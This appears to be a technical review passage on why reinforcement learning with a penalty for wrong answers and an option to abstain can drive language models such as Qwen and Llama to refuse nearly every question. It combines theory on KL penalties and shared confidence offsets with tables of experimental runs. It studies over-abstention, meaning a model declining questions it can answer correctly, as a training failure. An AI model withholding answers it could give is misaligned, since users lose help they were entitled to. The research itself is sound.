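In practice they can be nearly parallel. Bottman and Oblomkov measured the inner products in the model they had fine-tuned to judge whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The average inner product between a statement that follows and one that doesn't was 1.03 times the average between two that don't. So an update on either kind of statement moved the verdict on every statement by about the same amount, as if the model had one adjustable offset shared by all of them.

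In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter coding model was trained to judge whether short programs were correct. It initially called 80% of correct programs correct. In one run, it was trained only on buggy programs, with a reward that favored the verdict "buggy" plus a working counterexample. After 30 steps, it called every correct program buggy. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes similar interference in problem solving, where learning to solve some problems makes a model less likely to produce correct solutions to others.

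Research on language models suggests that abstention on many questions also depends on a shared internal mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), strengthening one internal feature associated with unknown names made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) found a smaller effect with the same intervention, which raised abstentions on 400 questions about unknown names from 132 to 316.

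Two other studies found directions in a model's activations that work similarly. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that moving the activations toward "unfamiliar" made a model refuse every question about well-known names. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), adding one direction shared by three benchmarks raised abstention to 78–100%, depending on the model, while random directions of the same size never raised it above 13%. Because these experiments changed the activations directly, they show that a general control exists, but not that reinforcement learning uses it.

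### A model with a separate setting for each question

Che and colleagues prove that collapse would not happen without this sharing. Suppose each question has its own log-odds x, which start at x₀. As before, g is the designed gain, the average reward for answering, and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Training changes x at a rate of

p(1 − p) × [g − β(x − x₀)].

The factor p(1 − p) is never negative, so the sign of the bracket determines whether x rises or falls. The bracket is zero at x = x₀ + g/β. If β = 0.01 and the model starts out answering 88% of the time, x₀ is about 2. On a question with a gain of +0.25, x then settles at about 27 and the model practically always answers, while a gain of −0.65 leads x to settle at about −63, where the model practically never answers.

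Only questions very close to the threshold can end up on the wrong side, because the gain there is too small to outweigh the KL penalty. In a simulation with β = 0.001, this kind of learner answered 25.9% of questions, the same share as the ideal policy. Questions it should not answer did not affect the others.

### Three conditions for collapse

Che and colleagues show that a model can collapse when three conditions hold together. Within the class of models they analyze, removing any one condition prevents the collapse.

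1. Answering every training question loses reward on average. This is the case when the model's average accuracy is below t\*.
2. All questions share one confidence signal, and the signal is bounded.
3. Abstaining is a discrete choice, so the model either answers or earns 0.

In their model of the second condition, the log-odds of answering are c₀ + c₁φ. The signal φ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the question, while the offset c₀ and the weight c₁ are the same for all questions. Training on hard questions lowers c₀, and training on easy ones raises it. The log-odds of answering a hard question and an easy one can differ by at most the size of c₁.

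An example shows how the easy questions lose. Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, with q = 0.25, and 20% are easy, with q = 0.95. At λ = 4.5 the threshold is about 0.82. The gain from answering is −3.125 on a hard question and +0.725 on an easy one, so answering everything earns −2.36 on average. Let the model start out answering 88% of the hard questions and 98% of the easy ones. Each kind pulls on the shared offset in proportion to its share of the questions, its gain and p(1 − p). The table follows the pulls as the offset falls and c₁ stays fixed. (The figures come from a direct calculation, not from the paper.)

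| Hard questions answered | Easy questions answered | Pull from hard questions | Pull from easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 98% | −0.264 | +0.003 |
| 50% | 87% | −0.625 | +0.016 |
| 10% | 43% | −0.225 | +0.035 |
| 1% | 6% | −0.025 | +0.009 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | −0.0025 | +0.0010 |

At the start, the easy questions do little to raise the offset, because the model answers nearly all of them and p(1 − p) is close to zero. Their upward effect grows once the model begins to abstain on them, but it always remains smaller than the downward effect of the hard questions. So the offset keeps falling, and the model stops answering both kinds.

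The outcome would be different if the model were better at telling easy questions from hard ones. When it rarely answers either kind, the pulls balance if it answers easy questions about 17 times as often as hard ones. In the example, it answers them only about 7 times as often.

A smaller penalty also helps prevent collapse. At λ = 1, answering gains −0.5 on hard questions and +0.9 on easy ones. Answering everything still loses 0.22 on average, so the first condition holds. But the pulls balance when the model answers about half of the easy questions and 13% of the hard ones, and it can then learn to separate them further. The first condition is therefore necessary for collapse but doesn't guarantee it.

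### Why the KL penalty does not pull the model back

The KL penalty is supposed to stop a model from drifting this far from its starting behavior. For the choice between answering and abstaining, the divergence from a starting answer rate p₀ is

KL = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

Its derivative with respect to p is x − x₀, the distance that the log-odds have moved. Training adjusts the log-odds, though, and a small change in x changes p by only p(1 − p) times as much. The derivative with respect to x is therefore

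p(1 − p)(x − x₀).

The reward's gradient contains the same factor p(1 − p), so the reward's push toward abstaining and the KL penalty's pull back both weaken as the answer rate approaches zero. The pull weakens slightly more slowly because the gap between x and x₀ keeps growing, but the gap grows only logarithmically as the answer rate falls. With typical coefficients, the two forces balance at an extremely low answer rate. Che and colleagues give an example with β = 0.01 in which the balance lies near 10⁻¹³.

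The total KL penalty for abstaining on every question is also small. Going from an answer rate of 88% to zero adds a penalty of ln(1/0.12), or 2.1, before weighting by β. At β = 0.01, this lowers the objective by 0.02, while in the example above the same change would raise the reward by more than 2 points. Using accuracies based on a public benchmark, Che and colleagues calculated how large β must be before a model does better by staying at its starting point. The threshold ranged from 0.139 for a model that starts out answering 80% of questions to 0.041 for one that starts out answering 99.9%. They put the usual range of β at 0.001 to 0.05.

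The penalty is weaker still if training has changed the content of the model's answers. It applies to that change only when the model answers, so abstaining avoids that part of the penalty. An entropy bonus, another common safeguard that rewards a model for keeping its choices varied, doesn't help either, because its gradient also contains p(1 − p).

However, the KL penalty's pull depends on the order of the two distributions. Reversing the order to average over the starting model's choices instead of the current model's gives a derivative of p − p₀. This approaches −p₀ as the model stops answering, so the pull does not vanish. The next table compares the forces on a question with a gain of −0.65, for β = 0.01 and a starting answer rate of 88%.

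| Answer rate p | Push from the reward | Pull from the usual KL penalty | Pull from the reversed KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.16 | +0.0050 | +0.0038 |
| 10% | −0.059 | +0.0038 | +0.0078 |
| 1% | −0.0064 | +0.00065 | +0.0087 |
| 0.1% | −0.00065 | +0.00009 | +0.0088 |

With the reversed penalty, the answer rate would stop falling at about 1.3%. The model would still abstain almost every time, but about one in ten groups of eight responses would contain an answer, so it could keep learning which questions to answer.

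GRPO does not always use the first direction, which Che and colleagues say is the normal one in training. Tang and Munos (2025) found in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the penalty formula in GRPO's published pseudocode estimates the usual KL divergence correctly, but that differentiating this estimate gives, on average, the gradient of the reversed divergence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that nearly every GRPO implementation does this. An exception is a variant in the verl library, described in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), that restores the usual gradient. DAPO drops the KL penalty.

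Even where a trainer uses the reversed gradient, the pull may be weaker in practice than the table suggests. Almost all of it comes from the rare groups that contain an answer. At an answer rate of 0.01%, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight contains one. The pull on that answer is very large, but a trainer that caps the size of its updates would remove most of it. In the other groups, the pull is again proportional to p. No experiment has compared the two directions in a collapsing language model, so it is unclear how much protection GRPO's own version provides.

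### Why the reward rises while the model falls silent

A model that answers too many hard questions has a negative average reward. Abstaining on every question earns exactly 0, so the average reward rises as the model collapses into always abstaining.

The shape of the rise follows from the same factor. Once p is small, the log-odds change at a rate of about pg, where g is negative. Since p is then roughly e^x, this means that 1/p grows at a constant rate, equal to the size of g. After a training time t, the answer rate is about 1/(|g|t) and the average reward is about

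p × g ≈ −1/t.

A harsher penalty makes the answer rate fall faster but doesn't change this curve. Che and colleagues prove a version of this result for their model with a shared signal. In that model, the reward approaches zero at least as fast as 1/t, up to a constant, and at most a logarithmic factor faster. With group normalization and large groups, the reward approaches zero faster, at about 1/t², as long as the answer rate is well above 1/G, where G is the group size.

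On the mix of hard and easy questions above, the average reward is −2.36 for answering everything, 0 for answering nothing and 0.145 for answering only the easy questions. Moving from answering everything to answering nothing therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement. A developer who watched only the average reward would have trouble telling this collapse from success. They could tell the two apart by also tracking how often the model answers questions it is known to get right.

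The model can escape from this state. Whenever it does answer, the updates still increase the weight on the confidence signal, which makes it favor questions where the signal is high. Once it answers easy questions often enough compared with hard ones, the updates start to raise the shared offset. But the updates also contain the factor p(1 − p), so the weight grows only with the logarithm of the training time, and doubling the weight takes roughly the square of the time.

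Che and colleagues simulated this at λ = 4.5 with a population of questions, half with 90% accuracy and half with 20%. The average reward became positive at a time of about 11,500, in the simulation's own units. Deployed models often use greedy decoding, which always picks the more likely option, so such a model would answer a question only when its answer rate exceeded one half, which happened between times 30,000 and 50,000. The model had still not recovered by 10 million with a weaker confidence signal or, oddly, with a stronger one.

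Two changes to the simulation support the explanation. With an unbounded confidence signal, the model escaped by about time 10,000 and reached the best possible reward. With λ = 1, the average accuracy of 55% is above the threshold of 50%, so the first condition fails, and the model never collapsed.

### Collapse in full models

The proofs cover a decision rule with four adjustable parameters. To see whether a whole language model behaves the same way, Che and colleagues trained every parameter of two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in three runs with different random seeds and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one run. The training data were short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The model answered correctly 15% to 35% of the time on about 80% of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%. The threshold was 0.82, as in the example above.

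The model's first token had to be either a symbol for answering or a symbol for refusing, and a refusal ended the response. The researchers could therefore read the exact probability of answering each question instead of estimating it from samples. They tracked this probability on 500 easy questions kept out of training.

The runs used a leave-one-out advantage (an answer's reward minus the average reward of the other answers in its group), which is proportional to the mean-centred advantage and is not divided by the standard deviation. Group normalization therefore cannot have caused the collapse. It moves the threshold, but a model can stop answering without it.

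| Run | Median answer probability at the start | At step 10 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, full reward (3 runs) | 1.000 | 0.004–0.008 | below 0.00002 |
| 1.5B, no reward signal from hard questions (3 runs) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7B, full reward (1 run) | 0.555 | collapsed | 1.0 |
| 7B, no reward signal from hard questions (1 run) | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

Within ten steps, the smaller model went from answering the typical easy question almost every time to answering it less than once in a hundred attempts, a drop of at least 12 in log-odds. A change that fast leaves the model little time to learn which questions it should keep answering.

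The model could still answer the questions. At four points during training, Che and colleagues forced it to answer each of the 500 questions 256 times, and between 94% and 97% of the answers were correct. For 432 to 461 of the questions, depending on the run, they were statistically confident at all four points that the accuracy was above the threshold. They measured the collapse only on these questions, so the model was clearly over-abstaining.

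The control runs used the same questions and random numbers but set the advantages on hard questions to zero, while keeping the KL penalty on them. The answer probability on easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every measurement, so the reward signal from the hard questions must have caused the collapse on the easy ones. The control does not show that the collapse spread through a bounded confidence signal, because removing the hard questions' rewards would also block any other shared route.

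The measured gradients fit the account of the KL penalty. At the end of the collapsed 1.5B runs, the reward gradient was exactly zero on a fixed batch of questions because the model no longer sampled any answers. The gradient of the KL penalty on the choice to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control run, the reward gradient was 108 at the same step. These runs used the usual KL direction, so they do not test the reversed gradient that GRPO's published formula produces.

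The 7B model started out more cautious. Given the option to abstain, it answered only about half of the questions it could get right. Training corrected this in the control run, but with the full reward the model's answer probability collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, the median probability was back at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many easy questions.

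The theory predicts a late escape of this kind, with timing that is very sensitive to the details, which may be why none of the 1.5B runs escaped in 8,000 steps. With only one run at 7B, it is hard to tell whether size made the difference. Either way, a developer who stopped training at step 5,000 would have kept a model that abstained on almost every question.

The experiment's mix of questions made collapse more likely than it would be in ordinary training. Che and colleagues chose the mix so that the first condition would hold by a wide margin. Average accuracy was only about 46%, against a threshold of 82%, even after a manual check of 3,600 grades found some correct answers that the automatic grader had missed. The mix also left out questions of medium difficulty.

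The forced first token also matters because it makes the model decide whether to abstain at a single point, before it has written anything about the question. A model that reasons first could abstain at many points and in many different words, and Che and colleagues did not test such free-form refusals. Both of their models were from the Qwen2.5 family and answered short factual questions.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this independently on a different kind of question, training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics with the ternary reward and mean-centred advantages. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct, so answering everything should lose reward once the penalty λ exceeds 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. No run with a penalty below that value collapsed, but both runs with a penalty of about 9.4 did, and the model ended up answering at most 3% of the test problems.

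In one run with a penalty of about 2.9, slightly above the predicted limit, the model kept answering. In Bottman and Oblomkov's explanation of such cases, training lowers the answer rate but also raises accuracy. If accuracy passes the threshold before the model stops answering, answering again has a higher average reward than abstaining. Che and colleagues' proofs only partly account for this, since the simplest version holds the model's accuracy fixed.

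### How often does answering everything lose reward?

The first condition depends on the model, the questions and the penalty. Che and colleagues used a public benchmark to look for evidence of how common it is. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 factual questions from 42 fields, including law, health and software engineering. Each model was told to answer only if it was confident, and was scored with the ternary reward at λ = 1, multiplied by 100.

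Only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. The other 33 models gave more wrong answers than correct ones, even though they could abstain. If the questions they skipped were no easier than the ones they answered, all 33 would have lost reward by answering everything.

A model with a positive score can still meet the condition. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly, and it mostly abstained on the remaining third. To get half of all the questions right, it would have needed to answer about 43% of that third correctly.

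Che and colleagues also argue that ternary training would at first push those 33 models toward abstaining. They assume that each model answers whenever its confidence exceeds a sharp cutoff. Training then acts mainly on questions near the cutoff, where p(1 − p) is largest, and a model with a negative score usually gets those wrong. But abstaining is the right choice on such questions at λ = 1, so the initial push becomes a collapse only if it spreads to questions the model can answer. A benchmark score is not enough to tell whether it would.

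The scores have also changed a lot since 2025. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, so at λ = 1 it would gain reward by answering all of them.

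A score of 46 with 68% correct means about 22% of the model's responses are wrong. Even if it knew the answer to every question it skipped, its accuracy could not exceed 78%, which is below the 82% threshold Che and colleagues used. The same model on the same questions can therefore fail the first condition at λ = 1 and meet it at λ = 4.5.

Jackson and colleagues tested their benchmark questions on leading models and kept those that were difficult enough to separate the models' scores. A developer chooses training questions for other reasons and can include as many easy ones as needed. The relevant figure is therefore the model's accuracy on the training questions when it has to answer all of them, rather than its accuracy on the benchmark.

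The Llama model that Gao and colleagues trained on NaturalQuestions is closer to the real case. Before training, it would have scored under 45% on the test questions even if it had known every answer it withheld. The first condition therefore held at λ = 1, assuming the training questions were about as hard. Training with the ternary reward made it abstain on about half of the test questions, which is more than the designer would want but far from all of them.

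## Why do some runs learn to abstain well and others collapse?

In other published runs with the ternary reward at λ = 1, the trained models abstain on between about 6% and 100% of questions like those they were trained on. Some answer more questions correctly than before training, while others lose most of their correct answers.

### Eleven runs at λ = 1

Three groups trained models in similar enough ways to compare. Gao and colleagues used NaturalQuestions without retrieved documents. Wei and colleagues used CRAG, with and without retrieved web pages in the prompt. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two smaller models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

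All three used GRPO with group normalization. Jha and colleagues used Hugging Face's trainer, which divides by the standard deviation unless the user switches this off. At λ = 1, dividing by it leaves the threshold at 0.5, so neither the penalty nor the advantage formula can explain why these results differ.

The table orders the runs by starting accuracy, the share of the model's answers, excluding abstentions, that were correct before training. Several figures were calculated from the published scores using simple arithmetic.

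| Model | Test questions | Starting accuracy | Abstaining, before → after | Correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NaturalQuestions | 34% | 32.5% → 83.0% | 23.0% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRAG, no retrieval | 39% | 21.3% → 66.4% | 30.6% → 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NaturalQuestions | 41% | 6.0% → 53.6% | 38.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG, no retrieval | 47% | 15.4% → 45.0% | 40.1% → 38.7% |
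| Granite-3.3-2B | MedMCQA | 48% | 6.6% → 78% | 44.8% → 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | CRAG, retrieval | 49.8% | 9.5% → 45.7% | 45.1% → 38.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CRAG, retrieval | 51% | 7.9% → 29.6% | 47.0% → 48.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG, retrieval | 53% | 7.7% → 24.0% | 48.8% → 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRAG, retrieval | 56% | 12.6% → 32.3% | 49.0% → 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CRAG, retrieval | 67% | 16.7% → 23.6% | 56.2% → 58.2% |
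| Qwen3-4B | MedMCQA | 71% | 7.3% → 16% | 65.4% → 55.7% |

All six models that started below 50% gave fewer correct answers after training, while four of the five that started above 50% gave more. The exception is Qwen3-4B, which Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so chance could easily move its figures by five points.

Giving fewer correct answers is not always a failure, because the average reward can still rise, as it did for every model in the table except Qwen3-4B. But Qwen2.5-7B lost about half of its correct answers on NaturalQuestions, and Granite lost two thirds on MedMCQA.

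TruthRL also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its wrong answers on CRAG fell from 26.4% to 17.3%, while its correct answers barely changed, from 58.5% to 57.9%.

### What retrieval changes

The CRAG runs allow the closest comparison because they include the same two models with and without retrieval. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and also tested on NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two contain questions that require combining several facts. The next table gives averages over all four datasets.

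| Model | Retrieval | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Correct after binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 37.7% → 44.4% | 54.1% → 18.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 38.6% → 37.6% | 46.5% → 14.6% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 32.1% → 31.0% | 53.1% → 20.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 22.7% → 18.6% | 61.4% → 12.9% | 28.6% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half in every row. Correct answers rose only for Llama with retrieval, on all four datasets. Qwen without retrieval gave fewer correct answers on all four. On MuSiQue, its correct answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6% and its wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%.

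Retrieval seems to help partly because it lets a model gain more from training. As the last column shows, the binary reward raised Llama's correct answers by 14.5 points with retrieval and by only 4.6 points without it. Training can teach a model to read web pages better, but it does less to supply facts the model lacks. Retrieval therefore raises both the starting accuracy and the accuracy that training can reach.

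Retrieval also lets the model check whether the pages contain an answer, which may make it easier to tell which questions to skip. The CRAG runs don't separate this from the effect of higher accuracy.

### Starting accuracy against the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov give a theoretical reason for the change near 50%. If all questions share one offset, their effects on it add up across the training set. With mean-centred advantages, the model becomes more willing to answer when its average q is above t\*. This average weights each question by p(1 − p), so it depends mostly on questions that the model sometimes answers and sometimes skips.

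For a prediction that a developer can make before training, they replace this weighted average with the starting accuracy, q₀. The ratio qr/b from their logic task then becomes q₀/t\*. They predict that answering survives if this ratio is above 1, which is the same as

λ < q₀ / (1 − q₀).

In their school mathematics runs, the model's starting accuracy was 0.701, so this limit was about 2.34. They chose penalties of 0.25, 0.8, 1.25 and 4 times the limit. Each run lasted 100 steps, after which they tested the model on 500 new problems. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of these problems.

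| Penalty λ | Threshold t\* | q₀/t\* | Seeds | Abstaining after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1.90 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 0.65 | 1.07 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 2 | at least 99% in both |

Only the run at λ = 2.9 contradicted the prediction. The model kept answering at that penalty, but answering collapsed at 9.4, so the real limit for this model could be anywhere in between. Each of the two penalties nearest the predicted limit was tested with only one seed.

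### A race between improving and giving up

Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the survival of the run at λ = 2.9 to the model's accuracy passing t\* before the model stopped answering. That threshold was 0.75 on the training problems, and the model passed it within 40 steps. At λ = 9.4 the threshold was 0.90. Accuracy reached 0.80 with one seed and 0.77 with the other before the model stopped answering, somewhere between steps 40 and 80.

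Most of the rise in accuracy seems to be real improvement, not just the result of the model skipping hard problems. Bottman and Oblomkov checked this by looking at the runs with λ = 0.59, where the model hardly ever abstained. Accuracy there still rose within 60 steps, from 0.71 to 0.79 with one seed and from 0.73 to 0.79 with the other. This also suggests that the model had little chance at λ = 9.4, since even a model that kept answering was still well short of 0.90 by then.

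A stronger test would remove the reward for improving and check whether the model then collapses. Bottman and Oblomkov ran this test on their logic task, in which the model can claim that a statement follows from given facts or attempt to refute it. In the control runs, they rewarded attempted refutations at random, with a probability equal to the starting success rate. At the start of training, an attempt had the same average reward as under the original scheme, but getting better at refutation did not increase it.

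Nine pairs of runs had starting ratios below 1, with one run in each pair rewarded by the real checker and the other at random. With the real checker, the model was still attempting refutations at the end of five of the nine runs, and two more were undecided. With random rewards, all nine collapsed. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the real checker ended with refutation attempts on 68% to 85% of the statements that did not follow, while the four with random rewards ended at 1% or less.

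Chance matters a lot close to the threshold. At a ratio of 0.93, one checked run survived and another with a different seed collapsed, although the two looked alike for the first 30 steps. Before training on a harder version of the task, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a forecast that each of three checked runs had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None of the three recovered in that time.

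The random-payment control was not run for abstention. It would have given a reward of +1 to a random 70% of the answers and −λ to the rest, regardless of correctness. Without it, the evidence for a race in the mathematics runs is the timing of the improvement and the similarity to the logic task.

The race may also explain some of the λ = 1 results. On NaturalQuestions, the binary reward raised the accuracy of Gao and colleagues' Llama model from 41% to 56%, so the model had some chance of passing the 50% threshold with the ternary reward. Qwen reached only 37% even with the binary reward, and it abstained much more often than Llama with the ternary reward.

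But the prediction does not explain why most of these runs ended with a mixture of answers and abstentions. A model with a single shared offset would nearly always answer or nearly always abstain. The mathematics runs came close to this. At λ = 9.4, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At the two lowest penalties, it still answered most problems on which its accuracy was below t\*. The models trained on factual questions were much better at separating questions they could answer correctly from those they couldn't. For them, starting accuracy may predict the direction of the early updates better than it predicts where training ends.

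### What happens as abstaining pays more

Jha and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An abstention reward of r then gives a threshold of (1 + r)/2.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: correct | Granite: abstaining | Qwen3-4B: correct | Qwen3-4B: abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
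| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models do better with rewards for abstaining. Starting accuracy explains the results equally well. Granite started at 48%, and its abstentions jumped when the threshold went from 37.5% to 50%. Qwen3-4B started at 71%, above every threshold in the table, and never collapsed. One could tell the two explanations apart by training Qwen3-4B with an abstention reward above about 0.41, which would put the threshold above its starting accuracy.

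A finer series of experiments used Granite and competition mathematics problems. The model was first fine-tuned to say "I don't know" on questions it had answered incorrectly, then trained with 12 different abstention rewards. At the lowest reward, −0.95, it answered nearly everything, and about 27% of its answers were correct. It abstained on 26% of problems at a threshold of 0.2, 44% at 0.25, 81% at 0.375 and 96% at 0.5. Again, the model came to abstain on most questions as the threshold rose past its accuracy.

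Abstention rose gradually in this series and was still only 6.6% at a reward of −0.9. In the TruthRL runs in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, the same reward caused an abrupt drop in answering. If Jha and colleagues kept their trainer's default settings, both sets of runs used group normalization, so normalization does not always cause an abrupt drop.

Wei and colleagues tested three abstention rewards on Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval.

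| Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the largest difference between correct and wrong answers. But that measure counts an abstention as 0, so it favors the run trained with that reward. If an abstention is worth +0.5, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher, 51.6 points to 49.2. If it is worth −0.5, the model trained with 0 still scores higher, 25.2 to 23.1. The best training reward therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth in use, though the two don't have to be equal.

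The run with +0.5 also fits poorly with the starting-accuracy prediction. Its ratio q₀/t\* was about 0.71, lower than in the mathematics runs that collapsed, but the model still answered two thirds of the questions. Retrieval may have helped it choose which questions to answer. Group normalization may also have kept it answering, because with a penalty above 1 it tends to make a model less cautious than the designer intended. Bottman and Oblomkov trained without the division, so the two results are not directly comparable.

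### Over-abstention that fades, and collapse that stays

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried much larger penalties with mean-centred advantages. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out which characters tell the truth and which lie. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy and the rest were hard. Each run used a different penalty.

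| Penalty λ | Threshold t\* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | About 15% wrong, almost no abstentions |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 0.5 to 0.83 | Under 2% wrong; abstains on roughly 5–10% of easy and 60–95% of hard puzzles |
| 10 | 0.91 | Under 1% wrong after a long spell of over-abstention |
| 20 | 0.95 | Abstains on every puzzle |

At λ = 10, abstention on the easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and then fell back to 10% by step 300. On the hard puzzles it stayed above 95%. If training had stopped at step 80, the run would have looked like a collapse.

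Mohamadi and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the model was learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the model may have recovered because its answers became accurate enough before it stopped answering altogether. The two explanations are compatible, and both predict a dip followed by a recovery. Running the random-payment control on these puzzles would help show how much of the recovery depended on better answers.

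The model that collapsed when trained at λ = 20 missed a much better way of behaving under that penalty, one that the same starting model learned when trained at λ = 10. Mohamadi and colleagues scored all of their trained models at every penalty. The model trained at λ = 10 earned an average of 0.559 when scored at λ = 20, while a model that always abstains earns 0.

In these runs, responses that broke the required format or ran past 4,096 tokens also received a penalty, equal to half the wrong-answer penalty λ. Working through a hard puzzle takes many more tokens than writing "I don't know", so a larger λ also made long reasoning riskier. This may explain some of the extra abstention at λ = 20.

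The results on competition mathematics were milder. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder levels of the MATH dataset, with penalties λ from 0 to 10. At λ = 0, it almost never abstained, and 88.6% of its answers were right, just below the threshold of 91% for λ = 10. At λ = 1, it abstained on about 6% of the problems. At λ = 10, it abstained on 34% without collapsing. It cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, and 95.8% of the answers it gave were right.

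However, they chose the version of each mathematics model with the highest reward on a validation set. This is sensible in practice, but it can hide a collapse later in training.

The easy and hard puzzles may have been unusually simple to tell apart. In Che and colleagues' full-model runs, which also mixed easy and hard questions but used a much smaller penalty of about 4.5, abstention spread to nearly all the easy questions within ten steps. The two experiments differ in the model, the task, the mix of questions and whether the model reasons before deciding, so we can't tell from them which difference matters most.

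### Batch size and training data

Gao and colleagues compared batches of 64, 128 and 256 questions on NaturalQuestions. With the ternary reward, correct answers fell early in training at all three sizes, and with batches of 64 the model soon abstained on everything. With the binary reward, accuracy rose at every batch size.

A smaller batch makes each update noisier, which could push the model into abstaining before it recovers. It also means more updates at the same learning rate, since one pass over the 19,200 training questions takes 300 steps with a batch of 64 and 75 with a batch of 256. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Gao and colleagues searched over these three sizes for their main experiments, so the 54% and 83% abstention rates probably come from the better settings.

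A batch size of 64 does not always lead to collapse. Wei and colleagues used the same batch size, learning rate and KL coefficient, and their models kept answering. Both groups also tested the same two models on NaturalQuestions without retrieval and used the same judge model.

| Model | Trained on | Correct, before → after | Abstaining, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG | 43.9% → 43.8% | 6.9% → 25.3% |
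| Llama-3.1-8B | NaturalQuestions | 38.7% → 34.9% | 6.0% → 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRAG | 27.7% → 23.5% | 12.2% → 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NaturalQuestions | 23.0% → 11.9% | 32.5% → 83.0% |

Both models' abstention rates fell by about 30 points after training on CRAG. The training questions are one possible reason. Another is that Wei and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step and allowed up to 2,048 tokens, while Gao and colleagues trained it to answer directly in at most 64. Reasoning could raise accuracy and give the model more information before it decides whether to answer. Changing only the prompt in either setup would show how much reasoning matters.

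### How often the model abstains at the start

In the first table, Qwen2.5-7B abstains more often than Llama-3.1-8B in each setting, both before and after training. From the first step, frequent abstentions give GRPO more chances to reinforce abstaining. But Qwen is also less accurate than Llama without retrieval, so abstaining is more often the better choice for it.

With retrieval, Qwen is slightly more accurate than Llama but still ends up abstaining on more of the questions (32% compared with 24%). This suggests that the starting abstention rate has some effect independent of accuracy. However, the starting rate is not enough to predict the outcome. On NaturalQuestions, Granite and Llama started at almost the same rate, but Granite ended at 78% and Llama at 54%.

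A very low starting abstention rate causes the opposite problem. On competition mathematics, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of problems before training, so about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. With an abstention reward of −0.25, the model never learned to abstain and finished with 66% correct and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration.

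As a remedy, they fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning, replacing a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know". With an abstention reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. They present this as a success compared with the untrained model, but compared with the run that never abstained, it got 31 percentage points fewer problems right and 8 points fewer wrong. That trade is worthwhile only if avoiding one error is worth losing nearly four correct answers.

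Their other method was to fine-tune the model to say "I don't know" only to questions it had got wrong. After this fine-tuning, Granite abstained on just 4% to 8% of MedMCQA questions at every reward from −0.5 to 0.1, compared with 78% at a reward of 0 without it. Jha and colleagues say that the fine-tuning left the model abstaining too much and that it never recovered, which fits the mathematics results but not the MedMCQA ones.

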